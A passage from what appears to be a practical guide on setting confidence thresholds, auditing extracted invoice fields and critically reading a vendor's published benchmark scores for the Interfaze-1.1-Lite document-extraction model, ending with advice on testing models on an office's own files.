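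Badly calibrated scores can still put values in a useful order. *PatchFinder* (2025) divides a scanned page into overlapping patches and uses a model's token probabilities to decide which predictions to trust. It reached 94% accuracy on 190 noisy scans with a model of only 4.2 billion parameters. Choosing between candidates requires only that better answers get higher scores. An office that can check 10,000 values a month needs the same ordering to find the most doubtful ones. It needs calibration, or a table like the one above, if it also wants to know how many errors remain.

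### Setting a threshold

The first step is to label a random sample of one's own documents, taken from several weeks of ordinary work, with the bad scans left in. The people labelling it should type the values without seeing the model's answers, since a plausible wrong answer is easy to accept. An empty field also counts as an error if the value is on the page.

The next is to decide how many errors are tolerable, which depends on what they cost. Checking a value is worthwhile if

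chance that it is wrong × cost of the error > cost of checking it

Suppose a check takes 15 seconds, which costs 12.5 cents at $30 an hour, and a wrong total costs $50 to fix. In the invented sample, 1.5% of the values scoring 0.90 to 0.97 are wrong, so leaving a total in that range unchecked would cost 75 cents on average. Above 0.97 it would cost about 7 cents, which is less than the cost of a check, so the threshold for totals should be 0.97. If a wrong item description costs only 50 cents to fix, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.80.

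These two thresholds assume that totals and descriptions have the same error rates at the same score, which may be false. Measuring each field separately is better. In a guide from Langfuse, which makes software for testing language model applications, a change to an extraction system makes some output worse, and the problem is visible in the scores for each field but not in the pooled score. Separate results require more invoices, though. With eight fields per invoice, 1,000 values come from only 125 invoices, and even a field with no errors in 125 could have a true error rate of almost 3%. It makes sense to label extra invoices for the two or three fields where mistakes are expensive.

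#### A worked example

Suppose an office uses a single threshold of 0.90. In the sample, 900 of the 1,000 values pass, and 4 of those are wrong, an error rate of 0.44%. Another sample might have contained two errors or eight, so the office also needs an upper limit. The margin of error that Han and colleagues used is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of values. It gives an upper limit of 0.88%, which is too low, because the formula works badly when errors are rare. With no errors at all it would give a margin of zero. An exact calculation, `binomtest(4, 900).proportion_ci().high` in Python's SciPy library, gives 1.13%.

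If the office processes 100,000 values a month, about 90,000 will pass. Around 400 of those will be wrong, and possibly about 1,000. The other 10,000 go to a person, which takes about 42 hours at 15 seconds each. Other thresholds would give these results:

| Threshold | Error rate among accepted values | 95% upper limit | Undetected errors a month | Values to review a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
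| 0.80 | 1.46% | 2.4% | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.44% | 1.1% | 400 | 10,000 |
| 0.97 | 0.14% | 0.8% | 100 | 30,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.97 would add 83 hours of checking and catch 300 more errors, at about $8 per extra error. The office should test whichever threshold it picks on a second sample, because a threshold that looks best on one sample usually does so partly by chance.

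Errors also add up within a document. If each of eight fields is 99.5% accurate and their errors are independent, the share of invoices with no errors is

0.995⁸ = 0.961

or about 96%. Of the 12,500 invoices that make up 100,000 values, roughly 490 would have at least one mistake. Errors usually cluster on bad scans, which would leave more invoices fully correct. At best the share would be 99.5%, with all the errors on the same invoices, and it can't fall below 96.0% however they are spread.

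#### Auditing accepted values

Nobody sees an accepted value again unless the office audits it. A simple audit is to check 300 randomly chosen accepted values each month. At an error rate of 0.44%, the office should expect to find one or two errors. It could investigate whenever it finds four or more, which would cause a false alarm in about one month in twenty. If the true error rate rose to 2%, this rule would detect the increase in about 85% of months.

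Changing the model version, number format, prompt or schema can change the scores as well as the answers, so each change needs a fresh labelled sample. This includes moving from interfaze-1-lite to Interfaze-1.1-Lite.

### What the threshold misses

Misreadings with high confidence scores pass any threshold, and raising it mostly sends more correct values for review. An independent second reading is more useful. If another OCR model reads an invoice number as INV-20931 and interfaze-1-lite reads it as INV-20981, a person can check the digit that differs. The comparison misses mistakes that both models make, so the second model should be of a different kind. It also requires another reading, which may be worthwhile only for invoice numbers and bank details.

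When the model misses a value, there is no confidence score to compare with the threshold, so the field isn't flagged for review. Tracking how often each field comes back empty can reveal these omissions. If 5% of invoices normally lack a purchase order number and the figure rises to 20%, the model may be missing the numbers, or a large customer may have stopped using them.

Changes in the mix of documents are harder to notice. Suppose 90% of accepted values come from clean PDFs, with an error rate of 0.2%, and 10% come from phone photographs, with an error rate of 2.6%. The overall error rate is 0.44%. If photographs grow to half of the accepted values, the overall rate more than triples to 1.4%, even though the model and the threshold are the same. An office can guard against this by auditing each type of document separately and checking every value on the first twenty or so invoices from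 a new supplier.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In the worked example, 36 of the 100 values below the threshold are wrong, so the monthly queue of 10,000 contains about 3,600 errors. If reviewers miss one in ten, 360 errors remain, almost as many as the 400 in the values nobody reviewed. A stricter threshold can make this worse, because only one in 67 values between 0.90 and 0.97 is wrong, and someone who has just approved sixty correct values in a row is likely to approve the next one without checking it carefully.

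An office can measure how many errors reviewers miss by adding known errors to the queue. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, they are missing about 20%, though with so few test cases the true figure could be from 10% to 34%. For the most important fields, the reviewer can type the value from an image of the relevant part of the page before seeing the model's answer. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but the software can then compare two separate readings. The image should include some of the surrounding page, because a tight crop of the wrong date looks as convincing as a crop of the right one.

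## Reading the benchmark results

The benchmark table on Interfaze's November home page has no scores for interfaze-1-lite, and the company's November rankings for documents, speech and object detection omit it. The scores for its successor, Interfaze-1.1-Lite, are a poor substitute because the tables don't show how much the model changed between the two releases.

| Benchmark | Interfaze-1.1-Lite | Interfaze-1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
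|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in images (OCRBench v2) | 60.9 | 70.7 | 63.9 | 59.2 | 54.7 | 52.7 |
| PDF pages (olmOCR-Bench) | 83.8 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| Finding objects (RefCOCO) | 83.8 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 69.2 | 25.0 | 67.0 |
| Speech, error rate (VoxPopuli) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | – | – | – |
| Structured Output Benchmark | 81.5 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 78.4 | 75.1 |
| Database queries (Spider 2.0-Lite) | 48.9 | 52.9 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
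| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 85.9 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 78.3 | 73.6 | 82.8 |
| Multilingual questions (MMMLU) | 87.8 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 87.3 | 89.7 | 75.3 |
| Questions about images (MMMU-Pro) | 73.2 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 53.3 | 68.7 | 40.4 |

All the figures are percentages. Higher is better except on VoxPopuli, and a dash marks a model without audio input.

Interfaze-1.1-Lite beats all the outside models on five of the nine benchmarks: PDF pages, finding objects, speech, structured output and questions about images. At least one outside model beats it on each of the other four. It trails Interfaze-1 by only 1.9 points on PDF pages, but by 9.8 on text in images and 6.5 on science. The smaller model seems to have kept most of the larger one's ability to turn a page into text, but lost more on difficult images and general knowledge. An office may therefore notice little difference between the two on clean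 PDFs, but could notice a lot on phone photographs of receipts.

It also scores higher than Interfaze-1 on structured output, even though the company recommends Interfaze-1 for the highest accuracy.

### Where the scores come from

In July, Interfaze's home page listed nine scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The same nine scores appear in November under the name Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two different models could easily tie on one benchmark, but it isn't believable that they would tie on all nine to the first decimal place.

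Interfaze's *Model leaderboard* repeats the November table without explanation, and the pages for single benchmarks add to the doubt. In August, Interfaze's *RefCOCO* page listed 80.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. By November, the same score was listed for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The speech score may be even older. Interfaze's *VoxPopuli-Cleaned-AA* page lists 4.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and includes no later Gemini model, and the company's research paper has a dash in place of a speech score for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

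Most likely, somebody updated the model's name without rerunning the tests. The column probably shows results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, except for the speech score, which comes from Gemini 3 Flash. It therefore doesn't show whether Gemini 3.8 Flash is better or worse than Interfaze-1.1-Lite on any row.

The GPT-5.4 Mini column may contain a similar mistake. Its structured output score is 75.1%, the same score that Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, a July ranking of 29 models, gives to the older GPT-5 Mini. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-5.4 Mini. The match could be a coincidence, since it is only one number.

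The company's own scores have changed too. In Interfaze's May launch post, the larger model scored 89.9% on GPQA Diamond and 79.5% on structured output. By July those scores had risen to 92.4% and 80.5%, while the other seven stayed the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash, added to the table in the meantime, scored 91.4% and 80.2%, so Interfaze beats it on both benchmarks only with the new scores. An update to the model could explain the increases, but a developer that reruns only its own model gets extra chances to finish narrowly ahead.

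#### Who ran the tests

Interfaze attributes the data on its leaderboard to "independently run evaluations and model providers" without saying which scores came from which source. It ran the Structured Output Benchmark itself. The olmOCR-Bench scores it lists for Gemini 3 Flash (75.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (73.9%) also appear in the *Intelligent Document Processing Leaderboard* from Nanonets, another company that sells document software. The two companies probably took these scores from the same source, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

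The reported settings are also incomplete. Many models can reason at length before answering, which raises scores on hard questions and costs more. Interfaze's paper states that the larger model used its reasoning stage on the hardest items in the science, multilingual and image question sets, but not whether competing models used reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.9% on GPQA Diamond in the May table, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 78.3% in the November table. It is more likely that one of them had reasoning turned on and the other didn't than that the new version is 11.6 points worse at science.

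Interfaze chose rivals in its own price range, reasoning that people rarely use the most expensive models for high-volume work. This is reasonable for a hosted service, but it leaves out some stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.0% on structured output in the July ranking, half a point above Interfaze-1.1-Lite's later result. The newest OpenAI model in the November table is GPT-5.4 Mini.

The home page table includes no open-weight models from other developers. This is a more serious omission for someone who needs to run a model locally, because those models are the realistic alternatives to Interfaze-1.1-Lite. A few of them appear in the separate rankings discussed below.

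There seems to be no independent test of either lite model, so every published score for Interfaze-1.1-Lite comes from the company that sells it.

### OCRBench v2: text in images

OCRBench v2 tests how well models read and answer questions about text in images, in English and Chinese. *OCRBench V2*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, describes 31 kinds of scenario. According to BestHub's *OCRBench v2 Shows Gemini Leads Chinese OCR Ranking Yet Scores Only Pass*, the benchmark has 23 tasks in eight groups, with more than 10,000 public questions and 1,500 private ones.

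Interfaze doesn't specify whether it used the public or the private set, so it is unclear whether chance could explain the 3-point gap between Interfaze-1.1-Lite (60.9%) and the Gemini column (63.9%). If the score were a simple share of right answers, chance alone could produce a gap of about 1.3 points on the public set's 10,000 questions, or 3.5 points on the private set's 1,500.

The overall score is the average of the eight group scores, so one very low result lowers it considerably. This happened to the larger model's rivals in Interfaze's *Native OCR*, an earlier ranking without the lite models. The spotting group requires a model to read text and mark where it is. The larger model scored 59.2% there, and its four rivals scored between 3.5% and 13.9%. Leaving spotting out reduces the larger model's lead over Gemini 3 Flash from 14.9 points to 9.6.

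Scores that low are suspicious. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, *OCRBench v2* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 80.8 on spotting. It is a larger model than Gemini 3 Flash, but a difference of more than 70 points between closely related models could easily have a technical cause. For example, some models give coordinates in pixels and others on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and if a test reads one format as the other, it will mark correct boxes as wrong.

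The extraction group is more relevant to an office that extracts fields from forms. Interfaze scored 91.6% there, Gemini 3 Flash 89.9% and Grok 4.3 88.3%. Interfaze, the larger model, still led, but by 1.7 points instead of 14.9.

The official leaderboard also includes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, roughly the right size for a single GPU. It averaged 65.8 in March 2026, while Interfaze's own page reports 60.9 for Interfaze-1.1-Lite. If both were tested on the same questions, Nemotron is clearly better at reading text in images. It is worth including in any trial of open-weight models.

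### olmOCR-Bench: is a lead of 0.3 points real?

olmOCR-Bench measures how well a system converts PDF pages into text. It has 7,010 tests on 1,403 PDFs, and each test has only two outcomes, pass or fail. As Voxel51's *olmOCR-Bench* page explains, a test may check that a sentence is present, that a piece of text is absent, that two passages come in the right order, or that a table cell or a formula is correct. Some tests tolerate a few wrong characters. Fixed rules decide the result, so no second language model has to judge the answer.

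On this benchmark, Interfaze-1.1-Lite scored 83.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 83.5%. If every test counted equally, the 0.3-point difference would be about 21 of the 7,010 tests.

Suppose first that each model had taken its own random set of 7,010 tests. The margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the typical score and *n* the number of tests. With *p* = 0.8365 it comes to 1.2 points, four times the observed lead.

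That calculation is too pessimistic, because both models took the same tests. A test that both pass, or both fail, has no effect on the difference between them. Only the tests on which they disagree matter, and when the two scores are close the margin is approximately

1.96 × √(*d* ÷ *n*)

where *d* is the share of tests with different outcomes. If the models disagree on 10% of the tests, the margin is 0.7 points. Their scores in the benchmark's eight categories differ by 3 points on average, which suggests that *d* is at least 3%, and even then the margin is 0.4 points. Several tests often come from the same PDF, so one badly read page can cause several failures, and the true margin is larger. The two models are tied.

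The category scores in Interfaze's *Complex document processing* are more informative than the total. Interfaze-1.1-Lite leads only because of one category, in which it scored 90.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.5%. Without that category, Claude would be ahead by 1.1 points. If the scores follow the benchmark's usual order, the category is headers and footers, where a system passes by leaving repeated page headers, footers and page numbers out of the text. This helps someone converting a book, but an invoice's header may contain the supplier's name and the invoice number, so a system that drops it could do worse on invoices.

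The first two categories in that order test mathematical formulas, which make up a quarter of the overall score and have no bearing on invoices. Amazon Textract, an established document service, scored zero on both and came last overall with 55.3%. The third category, tables, matters much more to an accounts department, and it changes the ranking:

| System | Overall | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaze-1 | 85.7% | 86.4% |
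| Chandra OCR 2 | 84.3% | 87.9% |
| Interfaze-1.1-Lite | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama Parse 2.0 | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| Mistral OCR 4.0 | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| olmOCR v0.4.0 | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| Extend Parse 2.0 | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Reducto | 76.2% | 92.5% |

Reducto, a specialist service, ranks thirteenth of the 18 systems overall but first on tables. Interfaze-1.1-Lite does better on tables than the larger Interfaze-1. The gaps between Interfaze-1.1-Lite and Chandra OCR 2, a dedicated OCR model, are half a point overall and 0.9 points on tables, both too small to show that either model is better.

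Interfaze's olmOCR-Bench ranking omits several models. One is Nanonets OCR-3, which would rank first with the 87.4% that Nanonets reports, though Nanonets has the same interest in ranking first as Interfaze does. The ranking also omits two other OCR models, Surya OCR 2.5 and OCRia-nano-1, and any Gemini newer than Gemini 3 Flash, so it gives no category scores for the 82.3% in the home page's Gemini column.

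### RefCOCO: finding an object from a description

In RefCOCO, a model receives a photograph and a short description, such as "man in the red hat", and must return a box around the object described. The answer counts as correct if the area shared by the model's box and the correct box is at least half of the total area they cover. Interfaze-1.1-Lite got 83.8% right, compared with 82.1% for Interfaze-1 and 80.9% in the Gemini column of Interfaze's *RefCOCO* page in November.

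The benchmark is a weak guide to whether the model can highlight a value on a page. Its pictures show everyday scenes with fewer than 80 kinds of object, and its threshold is loose by the standards of a document. In Interfaze's sample invoice, the box around "$491.18" is 42 pixels wide and 14 high. If a model drew the same box 14 pixels too far to the right, the overlap score would be

(42 − 14) ÷ (42 + 14) = 28 ÷ 56 = 0.5

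and the box would pass. It would also cut off a third of the text, including the dollar sign and the 4.

Grok 4.3's 25.0% may be another case of confused coordinates. SAM 3 scores 59.9% on the same test in Interfaze's paper, but it doesn't read documents, so that comparison won't help anyone choose an OCR system.

### VoxPopuli: word error rate

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose Northwind's clerk says this 20-word sentence on the phone:

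> We can take the fifteen dollars off the bill if you send us the tax form by noon on Friday.

The model transcribes it as:

> We can take fifty dollars off the bill if you send us the tax form in by noon on Friday.

"Fifteen" has become "fifty", which is one wrong word. The first "the" is missing, and "in" is an addition. The word error rate is

(1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.15

or 15%. The missing "the" and the extra "in" are harmless, but "fifty" changes the size of the discount by $35, and the measure counts all three equally.

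The result also depends on how the test treats spelling and numbers. If the model had written "$15" for "fifteen dollars", a strict comparison would count one wrong word and one missing word, even though the transcription is correct. Tests therefore convert both texts to a standard form first, and different conversions produce different scores. For this reason, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of more than 60 speech recognition systems, applies the same conversion to all of them.

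VoxPopuli consists of recordings from the European Parliament. Interfaze used a cleaned subset, and its November ranking is short:

| Model | Word error rate | Seconds of audio per second of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 1.7% | 26 |
| Interfaze-1 | 2.4% | 209 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.9% | 143 |
| Interfaze-1.1-Lite | 3.0% | Not measured |
| Whisper Large v3 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 18 |

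The home page table shows Interfaze-1.1-Lite ahead of its only outside rival on speech because the table includes no specialist speech models. In a ranking that includes specialists, it is in the middle. A ten-minute call has about 1,500 words, so at the error rates in that ranking, Interfaze-1.1-Lite would make about 45 errors, Scribe v2 about 26 and Gemini 3 Flash about 60. The ranking doesn't include Cohere Transcribe, another specialist.

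Interfaze's ranking uses a cleaned subset of VoxPopuli, so its scores aren't comparable with those from other versions. The best result in Codesota's *VoxPopuli Multilingual Speech Corpus* is 5.55%, yet Whisper Large v3, an older model, gets 3.5% in Interfaze's ranking. The cleaned subset must be considerably easier, or the scoring more lenient.

A parliamentary speech is also much easier to transcribe than most business recordings, because one person usually speaks at a time, into a good microphone. Northwind's phone call has a narrow frequency range, interruptions and product codes. Word error rate doesn't measure whether speakers are identified correctly, so a transcript that attributes every sentence to the wrong person could still have an error rate of 0%.

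### The Structured Output Benchmark

Interfaze created the benchmark that comes closest to testing its main selling point. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) describes it. All four authors work for JigsawStack, the company's legal entity, and two of them founded it. The company partly offsets this conflict of interest by publishing the data, the scoring code and the models' outputs, so anyone can check the results or test another model.

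Each record has a text, a question, a schema and the correct answer in JSON. The benchmark has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on PDF documents and 115 on recorded meetings. Models receive checked transcripts instead of the pages and recordings, so the benchmark measures only whether a model can find the right values in accurate text and put them in the right fields. It does not test OCR or speech recognition.

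The main measure is value accuracy:

value accuracy = values that match exactly ÷ values in the correct answer

One record asks whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito had the same nationality. The correct answer contains six values: two names, two nationalities, "false", and a sentence of reasoning, "Hal Ashby was American, Ciro Ippolito is Italian." A model that writes "United States" instead of "American" loses a point. So does a model that words the reasoning differently, even if the reasoning is sound. With all five facts right and a different sentence at the end, the score is

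5 ÷ 6 = 0.833

or 83.3%. The best text score in the paper is 83.0%. The similarity is a coincidence, but fields like this one lower the highest score that a careful model can reach. They can't be in every record, because the best models matched about half of the text records completely.

Exact matching also rejects correct values that are written differently. In examples from *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), "First of December" fails to match "December 1st", and an ISBN fails because the model left out the prefix "ISBN:". Correct items in the wrong order count as wrong. If the JSON breaks the schema, every value in the record scores zero, including correct ones.

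#### A score that is mostly about Wikipedia

The overall score weights harder schemas more heavily and then combines the three sources. The total weights are 13,054 for text, 602 for documents and 343 for meetings, so text accounts for 93% of the result. For Interfaze-Beta, the larger model under its old name, the three scores in the paper are far apart:

| Source | Share of overall score | Interfaze-Beta | Best model |
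|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 93.2% | 82.1% | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) |
| Documents | 4.3% | 55.9% | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) |
| Meetings | 2.5% | 20.5% | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Together they gave 79.5%, the score that Interfaze published in May. The 81.5% for Interfaze-1.1-Lite is also an overall score, and the home page doesn't break it down by source. Readers who want to process documents should assume that this score depends almost entirely on Wikipedia passages.

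On documents, the category closest to invoices, Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B beat Interfaze-Beta by 11 points. Gemma's main advantage in this test was reliable formatting. Its JSON passed the schema check on 99.5% of document records, compared with 85% for Interfaze-Beta, and records that fail the check score zero. Among valid answers, accuracy was roughly 66% for Interfaze-Beta and 68% for Gemma, estimated by dividing value accuracy by the pass rate. With only 209 records, that two-point gap is too small to be meaningful. In practice, retries can partly make up for Interfaze-Beta's less reliable formatting.

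The answer key has weaknesses too. People wrote and checked the answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash produced first drafts for the text records, and Gemini models also reviewed the result. The key may therefore favour a Gemini model's wording over an equally good alternative. Random checks found errors in about 3% of the text records, and the errors found were corrected. Interfaze-1.1-Lite leads the Gemini column by 1.3 points, a difference that mistakes and preferences in the key could explain.

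Every model ran at temperature zero with a limit of 2,048 output tokens, and with reasoning turned off where possible. The limit is tight for a long table, and some models might do better with reasoning on.

#### 81.5% and "zero hallucinations"

The November home page advertises "zero hallucinations" and also lists a value accuracy of 81.5% for Interfaze-1.1-Lite. On this benchmark, 18.5% of the weighted values did not match the answer key, although the text given to the model contained the correct answer.

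Only some of the failures are hallucinations. Others are differences in wording or order, missing values, or correct values in a record that broke the schema. The benchmark has no published count of each kind, but the paper gives examples of values that the tested models invented. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target market as "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35". In another record, a "country music artist" became an "American country music artist", with no support in the text. Interfaze-1.1-Lite's score of 81.5% therefore doesn't show how many of the other 18.5% of values it invented.

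The benchmark has a second measure called faithfulness, which Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* describes as whether values are "grounded in the source context, not hallucinated". The name is misleading, because the formula measures how many words the output shares with the correct answer:

faithfulness = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the output)

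"15 to 35 years" has four words and "25 to 35" has three. They share two, "to" and "35", so the invented age range scores 2 × 2 ÷ 7, or 57%. An output can therefore get a high faithfulness score even when it contains the kind of error the score is meant to detect.

Enforcing the schema doesn't improve value accuracy much. When the authors tried it on three models with the meeting transcripts, accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points and stayed below 28%.

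Interfaze also describes value accuracy as the share of fields that software can use without human review, but this holds only if the software can identify which fields are correct. At 81.5% accuracy, someone would have to check every field if there were no way to tell correct values from wrong ones, so the confidence scores and arithmetic checks are very important.

### The four general benchmarks

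Interfaze includes tests such as Spider 2.0-Lite, GPQA Diamond and MMMLU, which covers 14 languages, to show the model's general problem-solving ability. These tests don't involve reading a page or listening to a recording, so they are relevant mainly to users who want the model to reason about what it has extracted.

GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. Interfaze-1 answered 183 correctly, two more than the model in the Gemini column, and Interfaze-1.1-Lite answered 170.

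MMMU-Pro is more relevant to documents because its college-level questions require a model to interpret diagrams, charts and figures. Interfaze-1.1-Lite scored 73.2%, ahead of Grok 4.3 at 68.7% and the larger Interfaze-1 at 71.1%. This suggests it may handle technical reports with charts well, though subject knowledge also affects the score.

### Testing the model on one's own files

Results on one set of documents can be very different from results on another. Singh and colleagues mention ExtractBench, an older test with 35 PDFs and 12,867 fields, on which leading models passed only 4.6% of the fields. A company will learn more about its error rate from testing the model on a few hundred of its own documents than from any of the scores above.

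**Files.** The labelled sample for setting confidence thresholds can be used here too, provided nobody used those files to write the prompt or the schema. Adjusting a prompt until it works on the test files makes the system look better than it will be on new ones. Twenty or thirty separate documents are enough for adjusting the prompt and schema. The sample should include documents with some blank fields, because only those can show whether the model invents values for them.

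A useful trial might compare the lite model with the office's existing system, a current general-purpose model and another open-weight model that fits on the same GPU. Each should get the original file in the best form it accepts. A text-only model will need OCR first, and any OCR errors then count against that combination, as they would in daily use. All the candidates need the same schema and field descriptions, and similar effort spent on the prompt. If the office would use reasoning in practice, it should turn reasoning on in the test and include the extra cost and time.

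For each run, the tester should record the exact model version, the date, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the output limit. If the version isn't recorded, one Gemini model's results could be reported under another's name. Running every candidate in the same week avoids comparing a new version of one with an old version of another.

**Scoring.** Before looking at any output, the tester should decide which differences don't matter. A program can convert all dates to one format and all amounts to plain decimals, and ignore capital letters and extra spaces in names. It shouldn't ignore anything in an invoice number. Each value then falls into one of a few groups that exact matching would lump together:

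| On the invoice | Model's output | Exact match | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net 30 | 30 days | Fails | Correct, different wording |
| INV-20931 | INV-20981 | Fails | Misread |
| PAID 06/30/2026 | Empty | Fails | Missed |
| No purchase order number | PO-4471 | Fails | Invented |

A clearer field description should fix the first group, a better scan might fix the second, and the last is a reason for caution with the whole system. No practical test can establish that a model never invents values. Even if it leaves all 300 blank fields in a test blank, its true rate of invention could still be as high as 1.2%.

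The simplest fair way to compare two models is to score whole invoices, counting an invoice as correct only if every required field is correct. Suppose two models process the same 300 invoices.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 240 | 24 |
| **Model A wrong** | 8 | 28 |

Model A is right on 264 of the 300 invoices (88.0%) and model B on 248 (82.7%). The models had the same result on 268 invoices, which don't affect the comparison. Of the other 32, A alone was right on 24 and B alone on 8. If the models were equally good, each of those 32 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.7% of the time (SciPy's `binomtest(24, 32).pvalue`). The office can be fairly confident that A is better on its invoices.

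If the split had been 18 to 14, A would have led by 1.3 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 60% of the time. The office should then treat the result as a tie and choose on cost, speed or confidentiality. With 300 invoices and this much disagreement, the margin of error is about 3.7 points. Halving it takes four times as many invoices, so a test that can detect a one-point difference may cost more than the difference is worth.

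A total can also hide which model is better on each type of document. Model A might do better on clean PDFs and worse on photographs, in which case the office could send each type to a different model. Each type needs its own count of disagreements, since a subset of 40 photographs will rarely be enough to show which model is better.

For speech, a person has to type out what was said, which takes several hours for each hour of audio. An hour has about 9,000 words, which gives a margin of error of at least 0.35 percentage points at a word error rate of 3%. That is small enough to distinguish Interfaze-1.1-Lite's published 3.0% from Scribe v2's 1.7%, but not from Deepgram's 2.9%. Northwind would learn more by also counting errors in names, amounts, dates and product codes separately, and by checking whether the transcript attributes each promise to the right speaker. If time is short, it can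 skip the full transcript, listen only for those items and compare them with the fields the model extracted.
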